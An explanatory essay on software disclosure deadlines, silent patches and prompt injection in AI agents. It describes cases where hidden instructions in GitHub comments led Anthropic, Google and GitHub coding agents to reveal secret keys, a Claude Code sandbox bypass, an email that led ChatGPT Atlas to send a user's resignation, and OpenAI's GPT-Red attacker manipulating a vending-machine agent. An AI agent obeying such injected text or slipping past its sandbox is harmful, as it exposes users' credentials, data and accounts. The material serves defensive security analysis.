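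A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor $9 million divided by *t*, so faster fixes cost more, and that users lose $10,000 for every day the flaw stays open. The total cost is lowest at 30 days, when the fix costs $300,000 and users have lost $300,000. But suppose the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, through lost sales and complaints. Its own costs are lowest at 60 days, when the fix costs $150,000 and its share of the losses is $150,000, but users have lost $600,000. A 30-day deadline can get the vendor to fix the flaw by day 30 if missing it would hurt the vendor enough. If the vendor misses it anyway, the flaw is published before users have a patch.

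Whether deadlines help therefore depends on how vendors and attackers react to publication. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If the rate were constant over time, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software. However, flaws do not become public at random, so some of the difference may be due to the kinds of flaws that were published. The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

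Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks, to study attackers in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006). On average, flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public and unpatched. Attacks jumped and then declined after a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell after it patched one that was already public. The jump probably happened because a patch shows attackers where to look. Christey and Wysopal had warned in 2002 that anyone could compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what had changed. So a vendor that withholds the details after releasing a patch may protect its customers less than it expects.

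These studies moderately support disclosure deadlines for the software of the early 2000s, but they can't show whether the deadline should be 30 or 90 days.

### Vendors' objections

In early 2015 Project Zero published unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies had missed the deadline. One company had scheduled its monthly update for two days after its deadline. Its complaint had some merit, because two more days of secrecy would have harmed users very little. Google responded with the 14-day grace period. It also stopped deadlines from falling on weekends and public holidays, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

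Vendors have also argued for years that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers the people who use the product. Project Zero replied that its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attacker needs. It said that turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill, that attackers with that skill had other flaws to choose from, and that patches usually arrived soon after a missed deadline. Google (2015) also argued that when its researchers find a flaw in an important product, advanced attackers often already know about it. This was plausible, but nobody outside the attackers' circles could check how often it was true.

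Another objection is that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products, as Schneier (2025) pointed out in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. This possible motive is relevant to judging what Project Zero chooses to investigate. It matters less for judging the reports themselves, because the vendor and other researchers can check whether a flaw is real. Project Zero also reports flaws in Google's own products, and the figures from its next experiment are unfavorable to Google.

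### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency. The team would publish the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the team wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and the update that reaches a person's phone or computer. For instance, a chip maker may fix its driver in May, but a phone maker may not ship the fix until September. If the phone maker knows a report exists, it can ask the chip maker about it.

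The trial let outsiders see when a vendor was staying silent about a reported flaw. Before it, someone who heard nothing from a vendor for three months could not tell whether the vendor had anything to disclose. Schneier had mixed feelings, because a notice that didn't indicate severity might cause needless panic. Willis answered that by 2025 nobody should find the mere existence of a flaw alarming.

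Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue reports on 3 November 2026, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel reports had been open for 231 days. This is a rather strong admission against interest, because Google would have had an obvious reason to leave those reports out.

The page shows less about the delay the trial was meant to reduce. It lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had dealt with, but for 46 of them the date the first user's device was protected is unknown.

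### How AI has strained the deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule with a fixed period, which will fall from 90 days to 60 and then to 30. Silvanovich (2026) attributed the change to AI in *Policy and Disclosure*. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers have similar help, so an undisclosed flaw is less likely to stay secret. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so there is much less point in waiting 30 days after a fix. The team also no longer has time to negotiate grace periods or argue with vendors about whether each flaw is fixed.

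In the invented example above, if AI quadrupled users' daily losses from an unfixed flaw and the cost of fixing it stayed the same, the best date for a fix would move from day 30 to day 15. AI may also make fixing cheaper, which would make the best date even earlier.

However, Project Zero's older argument that publication does little harm is now weaker, because it rested partly on the work needed to turn a report into an attack, and Silvanovich's account implies that AI now does much of that work. Her case for shorter deadlines therefore has to depend on attackers finding the flaws anyway. She concedes that publishing unfixed flaws immediately could harm users while vendors are still improving their processes, which is why the deadline shrinks in stages.

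Vendors told her team that a very short deadline might push its reports ahead of more serious ones, or lead some companies to stop trying to meet it. Project Zero had itself seen vendors put its reports before others that had no deadline. It argues that a demanding but realistic schedule will lead vendors to speed up all their repairs. The record so far suggests that many will struggle to meet such a schedule. Of the 74 reports in the 2026 table that were at least 60 days old on 3 November, vendors had fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days. Of the 84 that were at least 30 days old, they had fixed 18 (21%) within 30 days. These vendors were working to a 90-day limit and may move faster under a shorter one.

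AI developers now also report flaws in other people's software on a large scale. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a rising rate of rediscovery as the reason, since a flaw found by one model can increasingly be found by another. Anthropic publishes no figure for that rate, so outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust, although Silvanovich reports the same trend.

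Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. In May 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's count of 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects, 97 of them known to be patched. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087, with 629 known to be patched. The share known to be patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. More may have been patched, since maintainers can fix a flaw without telling anyone.

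The number of people available limits how quickly flaws can be checked and fixed. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming 94%. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without that check. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its Mythos model.

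Outsiders would like to check Anthropic's figures, but Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company withheld the details and in effect asked for trust. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report that reveals nothing about the flaw. When it later publishes the report, anyone can compute the code again and see whether the text has changed. Anthropic therefore can't quietly rewrite a finding, but the ledger can't show that an unpublished finding is real.

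Anthropic also disclosed that some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, past its own deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. This may well be kinder to a volunteer with hundreds of reports to read. But a deadline pressures a vendor only if the vendor expects the reporter to keep to it, and Project Zero's threats to publish are more believable because it has made ten exceptions in 2,103 cases.

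Some companies don't want the speed of AI to determine how quickly flaws are disclosed. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure must remain a human process based on trust. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let maintainers decide who learns first about flaws found by AI. Both approaches suit a maintainer who is trying to fix the problem, but if the maintainer isn't trying, they bring back the difficulty that led Project Zero to set deadlines.

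### Deadlines for weaknesses in AI models

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software flaws. If an agent can send an email without the user's click because a programmer forgot a check, the developer can add the check, and a 90-day deadline works as it would for a database. A deadline is harder to apply when the weakness is in the model. Christey and Wysopal already accepted that a flaw caused by insecure design might take longer than 30 days to fix. Prompt injection works because a model reads instructions and data as one sequence, and no developer can yet release a version without that weakness.

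A developer can respond quickly to a particular jailbreak by training the model to refuse that prompt or by adding a filter. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, every user gets the change at once. But a reworded prompt may still work, so there may never be a date on which anyone can call the flaw fixed. Silvanovich writes that it has always been hard to agree on whether a flaw is fixed when the vendor does not ship the code to users. For most leading commercial models, outsiders have neither the code nor a stable version to test.

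Publication is also riskier, because anyone can use the text of a working jailbreak, whereas a typical Project Zero report needed expert work before it was any use to a criminal. Culp's objection to recipes therefore has more force here than it had against software researchers. A reporter can publish what the attack achieves and which products it affects, and withhold the wording. But several developers may need the wording, because one attack can work on many models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that those who receive such reports do not pass them on by default.

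A deadline can still bring out information that customers need. A company that learns on day 90 that hidden instructions can take over its email assistant can stop the assistant from sending anything, even if the developer has no fix. But the developer is under less pressure than a software vendor. Apple and Microsoft were embarrassed in 2015 because they could have fixed their flaws in time. If an AI developer's competitors all have the same unfixable weakness, it can miss the deadline without looking worse than they do.

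## Silent patches, from firewalls to AI coding agents

A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to fix a flaw, but the vendor can fix it without telling anyone. Security researchers call this a silent patch. Normally the vendor publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and what customers should do. The flaw also gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Many companies run scanners that check their installed software against this catalogue, and these scanners usually miss a flaw that has no entry.

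### Fortinet's unannounced fix

Fortinet sells FortiWeb, a firewall that filters traffic to websites. On 6 October 2025 the security firm Defused detected an attack on it that used an unknown flaw. Anyone who could reach the firewall's management page could use the flaw to run commands as an administrator without logging in. Cybersecurity Dive reports the flaw's severity score as 9.1 out of 10, and CyberScoop's *Fortinet’s delayed alert on actively exploited defect put defenders at a disadvantage* reports it as 9.8.

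Fortinet released a version that fixed the flaw on 28 October, but its release notes didn't mention a vulnerability. It published an advisory and a CVE on 14 November, 17 days later, and confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. On the same day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies a week to deal with it.

For 22 days FortiWeb customers had no fix, and for another 17 they had one but no particular reason to install it. Customers who happened to update early were also worse off for not being told, because the attackers were creating new administrator accounts, which an update does not remove. A customer who installed the new version on 29 October would not have known to look for one. VulnCheck's *Fortinet FortiWeb Exploitation Hits Silently Patched Vulnerability* advised every customer to check. It also reported that one search engine for internet-connected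 devices found just under 300 FortiWeb firewalls and another found nearly 2,700. Researchers had not named any victims at that point, so the harm done during the 17 days is unknown.

A Fortinet spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had started work as soon as it learned of the flaw, and that it "diligently balances" its commitment to customers' security and its "culture of responsible transparency". This does not explain the 17 days. Rapid7, another security firm, was unsure whether Fortinet had patched the flaw deliberately or had made other changes that happened to break the attack. Ben Harris, the founder of the security firm watchTowr, suggested that Fortinet might have fixed the flaw without realising how serious it was. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a cover-up, a misjudgement or an accident, but customers were equally exposed whichever it was.

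### The argument for silence

Vendors have a reasonable argument for keeping quiet. Attackers study patches, as the honeypot study in the previous section suggested, and they can learn from an advisory which ones are worth studying. If a vendor hides the fix among ordinary improvements, its customers may have a few weeks to install it before attackers notice it.

VulnCheck replies that attackers watch new releases and take patches apart whether or not the vendor announces anything. When the vendor says nothing, customers lose the information they need to decide which updates are urgent. A large company receives more patches than it can install at once, and it tests each one first because a patch can break something else. Harris thought many FortiWeb customers had delayed the October update for these reasons.

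In an invented example, a vendor with 1,000 customers releases a security fix. If the vendor announces it, a fifth of the customers who haven't yet updated do so each day, compared with a fiftieth if it stays silent. If attackers start the day after an announcement, the customers spend a total of about 4,000 days exposed over the next month. Staying silent does as well only if attackers take about 24 days to work out the flaw. If they work it out by day 10, the total is about 14,000 days.

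The result depends on how strongly customers respond to an announcement, and it would be different for a vendor whose customers nearly all update automatically. The argument for silence was very weak for FortiWeb because attackers already knew about the flaw three weeks before the patch. If AI has sped up the study of patches as much as Project Zero reports, the argument is getting weaker for other products too.

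### Prompt injection in three coding agents

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found that AI vendors also kept quiet about serious flaws. He examined agents that work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. These agents start automatically or on request when somebody proposes a change or reports a problem. They read what that person wrote and often run on a machine that holds passwords and access keys.

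*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University hid instructions in this text and got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal the keys. All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The dates in the table come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

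| | Anthropic: Claude Code Security Review | Google: Gemini CLI Action | GitHub: Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 17 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | 8 February 2026 |
| Bounty | $100 on 25 November | $1,337 on 20 January | $500 on 4 March |
| Severity score in Guan's account | 9.4 out of 10 | None | None |
| Vendor's response | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added protective wording to the model's instructions | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |
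| Advisory or CVE | None | None | None |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that Anthropic asked Guan whether his method could also steal GitHub access tokens. When he confirmed that it could, the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. Anthropic had therefore privately judged the flaw critical, but its customers, who could have used that judgement, first heard of it when Guan published his account in April 2026.

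GitHub by default withholds secret keys from changes proposed by outsiders, so the attack threatened only projects whose owners had given those changes access to the keys. An advisory could have told those owners to remove the access and replace their keys. Anthropic's documentation update helped people who set up the tool afterwards, but someone who had set it up in September had no reason to reread the instructions.

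The fixes were also partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool still worked in principle, because the company had blocked one command and the agent could still use many others. He had not tried a full attack on the new version, so this is an expert's inference, but it is plausible because a reviewing agent that can run commands usually has several ways to read the same information.

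### Fixes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's main coding agent, can run commands inside a sandbox that restricts which servers they can contact. The sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Until Anthropic released a fix on 26 November, a setting meant to block all outside traffic allowed all of it instead.

Anthropic assigned this flaw a CVE, but only under the name of the software library that contained it. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan asked for a CVE naming Claude Code, and that the company refused because "The root cause is in the library". This is a fair point about cataloguing, since a flaw usually belongs under the component that contains it. But Anthropic makes both the library and the product, and Guan objected that most Claude Code users have never heard of the library.

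A second flaw let an attacker's server pass for one on the user's approved list. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the company says its own staff found the flaw, put the fix in the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. Guan reported the same flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. He accepts this timeline but complains that users got no advisory, CVE or release note, although the sandbox had been unreliable for more than five months.

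Anthropic's spokesperson told Lyons that "Anyone can view" the change to the code, which is true, but a user would have to find it among many others and recognise that it closed a security hole. Attackers are much more likely to make that effort. Guan also argued that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none, because its users wrongly believe they are protected.

Anthropic does announce some flaws in Claude Code. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes an advisory that Anthropic published in June 2025 about its extensions for code editors. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026043031* (2026) covers another flaw, which has a CVE under Claude Code's own name. In a way, these announcements make the silence about the sandbox more misleading, because a customer who has seen some notices may assume that Anthropic sends one for every serious flaw.

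Claude Code's changelog, a public list of what changed in each version, contains many more security fixes. Pik (2026), in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, reports that the security firm Backslash found more than 30 between April and early June 2026, including eleven in one release. One corrected a rule that users could set to stop the agent from reading certain files. The rule had not applied to the agent's search tools, which could still return those files' contents. Another corrected how Claude Code handled companies' lists of the outside tools that their staff's agents may use. A single badly written entry had made Claude Code discard the whole list without warning.

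These patches were less silent than Fortinet's because Anthropic described the flaws in the changelog. But Pik found that Anthropic sent no alert or email, so customers had to read the changelog to learn about the patches. Most users update automatically and were not exposed for long. Those at risk were cautious users, such as companies that test a version before adopting it and then keep it for weeks. CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* reported 16 versions in the first half of June and noted that developers typically wait a week or more before upgrading.

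Backslash sells software that tracks which versions a company's developers are running, so it benefits if customers worry about old versions. But anyone can check its count against the changelog, and Pik volunteers that he knows of no public evidence that attackers used these flaws. He also writes that Anthropic and its staff "patch fast and document more than anyone", and that vendors with fewer public fixes may simply be disclosing less.

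A reader who compares products by counting their published fixes can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one company fixes 40 flaws and publishes 30 of those fixes, while another fixes 60 and publishes 3. The reader would judge the second company's product to be safer, even though it needed more fixes.

### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft has announced some flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and kept quiet about others. Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and summarise a company's files. An audit log should record each file Copilot opens for a user, so that the company can later check, for instance, what a departing employee read. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that some of these records were missing. A user could cause the gap on purpose just by asking for an answer in a certain form.

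Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. In his account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Copilot's behaviour changed within a week, while Microsoft still listed the report as "reproducing". In August the company told him that a full fix would arrive on the 17th. It would not issue a CVE, because it issued them only "when customers need to take action to stay protected".

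This contradicted Microsoft's published policy. heise online's *AI assistant* notes that a year earlier Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, even if customers didn't need to do anything. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft said instead that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". He concedes that this reason fits the policy, though he disagrees with the policy itself. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers at all.

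The fix seems to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a test that repeated the kind of request that had caused the problem and found the files properly recorded. But the fix did not restore old records. Heise also reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI company, had shown the same gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so logs may have been incomplete for at least a year.

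In its first reason, Microsoft wrongly assumed that customers with nothing to install had nothing to do. A hospital that relied on the log to show who had opened patients' files, or a company that had used it to clear an employee of theft, had good reason to look again. The argument about attackers studying patches did not apply either. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and had fixed it for everyone, so an announcement after 17 August could not have exposed customers who were slow to update. The silence does not seem to have benefited anyone but Microsoft. Korman thought any organisation using Copilot probably had gaps in its log, because he had come across the problem by accident. He was guessing from his own experience, and Microsoft was much better placed to make an estimate.

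Two months earlier, Microsoft had handled a flaw called EchoLeak differently. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, although customers had nothing to install.

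The catalogue entry, reproduced in GCVE (2025), shows that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score is more believable because it rated its own flaw as worse than an outside assessor did. Microsoft also claimed there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real customers. Outsiders have to take that on trust because Microsoft holds most of the records that could show otherwise.

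Microsoft did the same for another Copilot flaw in June 2026. It wrote in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) that it had issued the CVE only "to provide further transparency". Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although the flaw's numerical score was just 6.5. The rating therefore doesn't follow from the score, and Microsoft's choice of rating can decide whether customers hear about a flaw. If the company keeps to its policy, a month with no Copilot CVEs suggests that it fixed nothing it considered critical, but customers can't infer anything about flaws like the one in the audit log.

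### What silence should tell a reader

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence might be informative. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally common, and a firm can either publish proof of its product's quality or say nothing. If every firm said nothing, customers would assume the average, 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. That lowers the average among the silent firms to 2, so firms with a 3 publish as well. The average then falls to 1.5, and firms with a 2 publish. Only firms with a 1 have no reason to publish, so customers can correctly assume that a silent firm's product is a 1.

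The argument assumes that firms can't lie, that publishing has no drawbacks and that customers know the firm has the information. In security, the last assumption is often wrong, because a vendor may be silent about a flaw it has never found. Publishing can also do harm, since an early announcement may help attackers while customers' systems are still unpatched. A vendor's silence is therefore much more ambiguous than in the model. The argument also assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence, which experiments can test.

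Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the model into a two-player laboratory game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or leave the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. The researchers also asked players what they expected others to do.

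Senders reported good numbers and withheld bad ones, as the theory predicts for the early steps. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank report, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. Some senders kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high. If only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the right guess after a blank report is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent, which stops the process that should have forced everyone to report.

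A company choosing a firewall faces a very different decision from a volunteer playing a laboratory game with five numbers, and a professional security team may be warier. But the players knew for certain that the sender had a number, which made their task easier in one respect. They could also have learned from feedback, which customers seldom get. Companies found out about the Copilot log and the Claude Code sandbox only because Korman and Guan published their findings.

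How worried a reader should be by a vendor's silence depends on how often the vendor announces the flaws it fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a vendor fixed a serious flaw in the last three months, and that it has announced nothing. If it normally announces 90% of such flaws, the chance that there was one falls to about 9%. If it normally announces 20%, the chance falls only to 44%, so the silence is very weak evidence that there was none. A reader can estimate a vendor's rate by checking how many of the flaws that outsiders made public had already been announced by the vendor. The estimate will be crude, because outsiders find only some flaws, and probably not typical ones.

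### When "by design" is a fair answer

Vendors also reject reports by saying that the behaviour is intended or that they already know about it. This can be reasonable. If a user switches off every confirmation prompt after a clear warning and the agent then runs a harmful command, the agent has done what the user allowed. A researcher who reports this has found nothing new, and the company doesn't owe anyone an advisory.

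A vendor's claim that a behaviour is intended is much less convincing if the product contains a defence against it. GitHub first told Guan that his attack was "a known issue" with no significant security risk, but also that it had been unable to reproduce it, and the two replies are hard to reconcile. Guan then showed from the product's own code that Copilot Agent had a filter meant to keep access keys away from the commands it ran, so GitHub had not intended to expose them. GitHub reopened the report, paid him and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". That description is probably accurate, and it explains why a full repair might take a long time. It also means that GitHub knew about the weakness before Guan reported it and could have warned its customers sooner.

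Anthropic was franker, saying that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is a valuable warning to new customers not to let the tool read strangers' text while it has access to secrets, but it is a weak reason not to notify existing customers. People use code review tools to examine code that others have submitted, so existing customers would naturally have used this one on untrusted text. Anthropic's own critical rating also shows that it did not consider the result harmless.

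A vendor will normally repair a flaw it admits is a bug, but behaviour it calls "by design" may never change. The customer then has to restrict what the agent can do or stop using it on untrusted text.

### Whether AI flaws should get CVEs

The Next Web places prompt injection flaws in a "grey zone" because they come from how a model behaves rather than from a coding mistake. The vulnerability catalogue works best for a flaw that is present in one version and fixed in the next. No version fixes prompt injection in general, so an entry for it would apply permanently to nearly every AI product. Scanners would flag all of them, and security teams would soon learn to ignore the warning.

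A CVE could also mislead people when a fix is partial. If Anthropic had registered one for Guan's attack and listed the version that blocked one command as fixed, scanners would have reported that version as safe, though the attack might still have worked with a different command.

These are good objections to cataloguing the general weakness, but they apply less to listing particular flaws. Guan's attacks did damage because the agents had powerful tools on the same machine as secret keys, and a vendor can restrict those tools in a specific version. An attacker can do the same harm with a key stolen through prompt injection as with one stolen through a buffer overflow. The catalogue can handle such cases, as its entry for EchoLeak shows. The entry describes the flaw as "AI command injection", has a dash in place of a version number and carries a tag for services that run only on the vendor's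 servers.

A sensible rule would be to issue a CVE when an attack gets past a specific control that the vendor can repair, such as a sandbox, a filter or a permission setting. A jailbreak that only gets a model to write something it should have refused would not qualify. Many cases would still be hard to classify. Google's fix for Guan's attack, for example, consisted only of new instructions to the model.

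Guan told Lyons that issuing CVEs or not can be reasonable, "but the advisory is a must". An advisory is more flexible than a CVE because the vendor can use it to explain that the fix is partial and to tell users which keys to replace and which old records not to trust. But a company with thousands of programs can't read every vendor's advisories by hand, and its scanners will mostly look for CVEs. Pik wants vendors of coding agents to provide a security feed that customers can subscribe to, so that they don't have to search the changelog for security fixes.

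## OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unsolved

In October 2025, a senior OpenAI executive admitted that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem, as the company was launching a web browser exposed to it. This was a much broader admission than a customer advisory about one flaw in one product. OpenAI has repeated it since then, and in July 2026 the company published detailed results from an automated attacker, so outsiders can compare what it admitted with what it later measured.

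### The Atlas launch and the December update

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent mode, in which ChatGPT reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. If the user is logged in to an email account, the agent can use that account. Shortly after Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on Twitter that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He expected attackers to put significant time and resources into tricking the agent.

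In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) welcomed Stuckey's candour. He had complained that the launch announcement mostly referred readers to a July system card for an earlier product. He was less impressed by Stuckey's "overlapping guardrails", because a motivated attacker will look for whatever gets past them. He wrote that 99% is a failing grade in application security. He liked "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.

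Stuckey also described a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, which would pause the agent if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and on a banking site, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another application. His quick trial may have missed some condition. Still, he could test Watch Mode because Stuckey had described a specific behaviour, whereas nobody outside the company could have tested the claim about guardrails in the same way.

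In December OpenAI updated the agent after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such attack. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox, and when the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that it was optimistic about reducing the risk over time.

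The post gave no success rate for attacks before or after the update, so readers couldn't tell whether attacks on the improved agent worked often or rarely. OpenAI did test GPT-5.2, its main model at the time, against known prompt injections and published the scores in its system card. But VentureBeat pointed out that the card did not break down attack success rates by type of agent, as Anthropic's did a few weeks later.

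### The comparison with social engineering

By March 2026 OpenAI was comparing prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal tricks a person into doing something harmful. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, written to look like routine office correspondence, that outside researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such attacks, because recognising a lie often takes context that the filter lacks.

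OpenAI compares its agents to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the worker, so it limits how much the worker can pay out. OpenAI tries to limit its agents in the same way. Its Safe Url mechanism is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, and then either ask the user first or block the transmission. OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of failed before this step because the model refused, but gave no count.

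This was more useful to customers than the December statement because it included advice on what to do about a model that an attacker can fool. That advice is close to David C's. However, the comparison makes the weakness sound more ordinary than it is. Willison had already observed that an AI system, unlike a friend, faces no social consequences for abusing your trust. Every copy of a model also shares the same weaknesses, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. But OpenAI can watch for attacks across all its users and block a new one for everybody, which Willison considered a real advantage.

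### How GPT-Red works

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much stronger automated attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) built it by training GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it achieves a goal. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main products.

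In each round of training, the system picks a task for a second model, the defender, such as answering a question from search results. It also picks something that GPT-Red, the attacker, may alter, usually a single search result, email or file. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender then carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task, so the defender can't do well simply by refusing to act. Both models learn from the result, and each has to improve as the other does.

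In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against a varied group of defenders, and it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. It discovered attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, so the defender mistakes the attacker's instruction for a conclusion it has already reached. Ye and colleagues independently found the same kind of attack in their work on role confusion.

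OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by reusing scenarios from a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The target was GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%.

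Some of this lead probably came from being able to practise. GPT-5.5 without the special training roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack, and did considerably better when it could try attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The damage was trivial, but many companies are giving similar agents control of prices and orders.

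### What the failure rates cover

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models in that family, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the user types the attack and tries to override the instructions of the company that built the application. Someone who uses Atlas to read email has more reason to worry about indirect injections, which arrive in other people's text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), citing an August update to the system card, reported a failure rate of 3.77% for indirect injections, about 75 times the rate for direct ones.

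In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added results for a newer model, including a test run by the security company Gray Swan.

| Test | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injection | Attempts that succeed | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | Attempts that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

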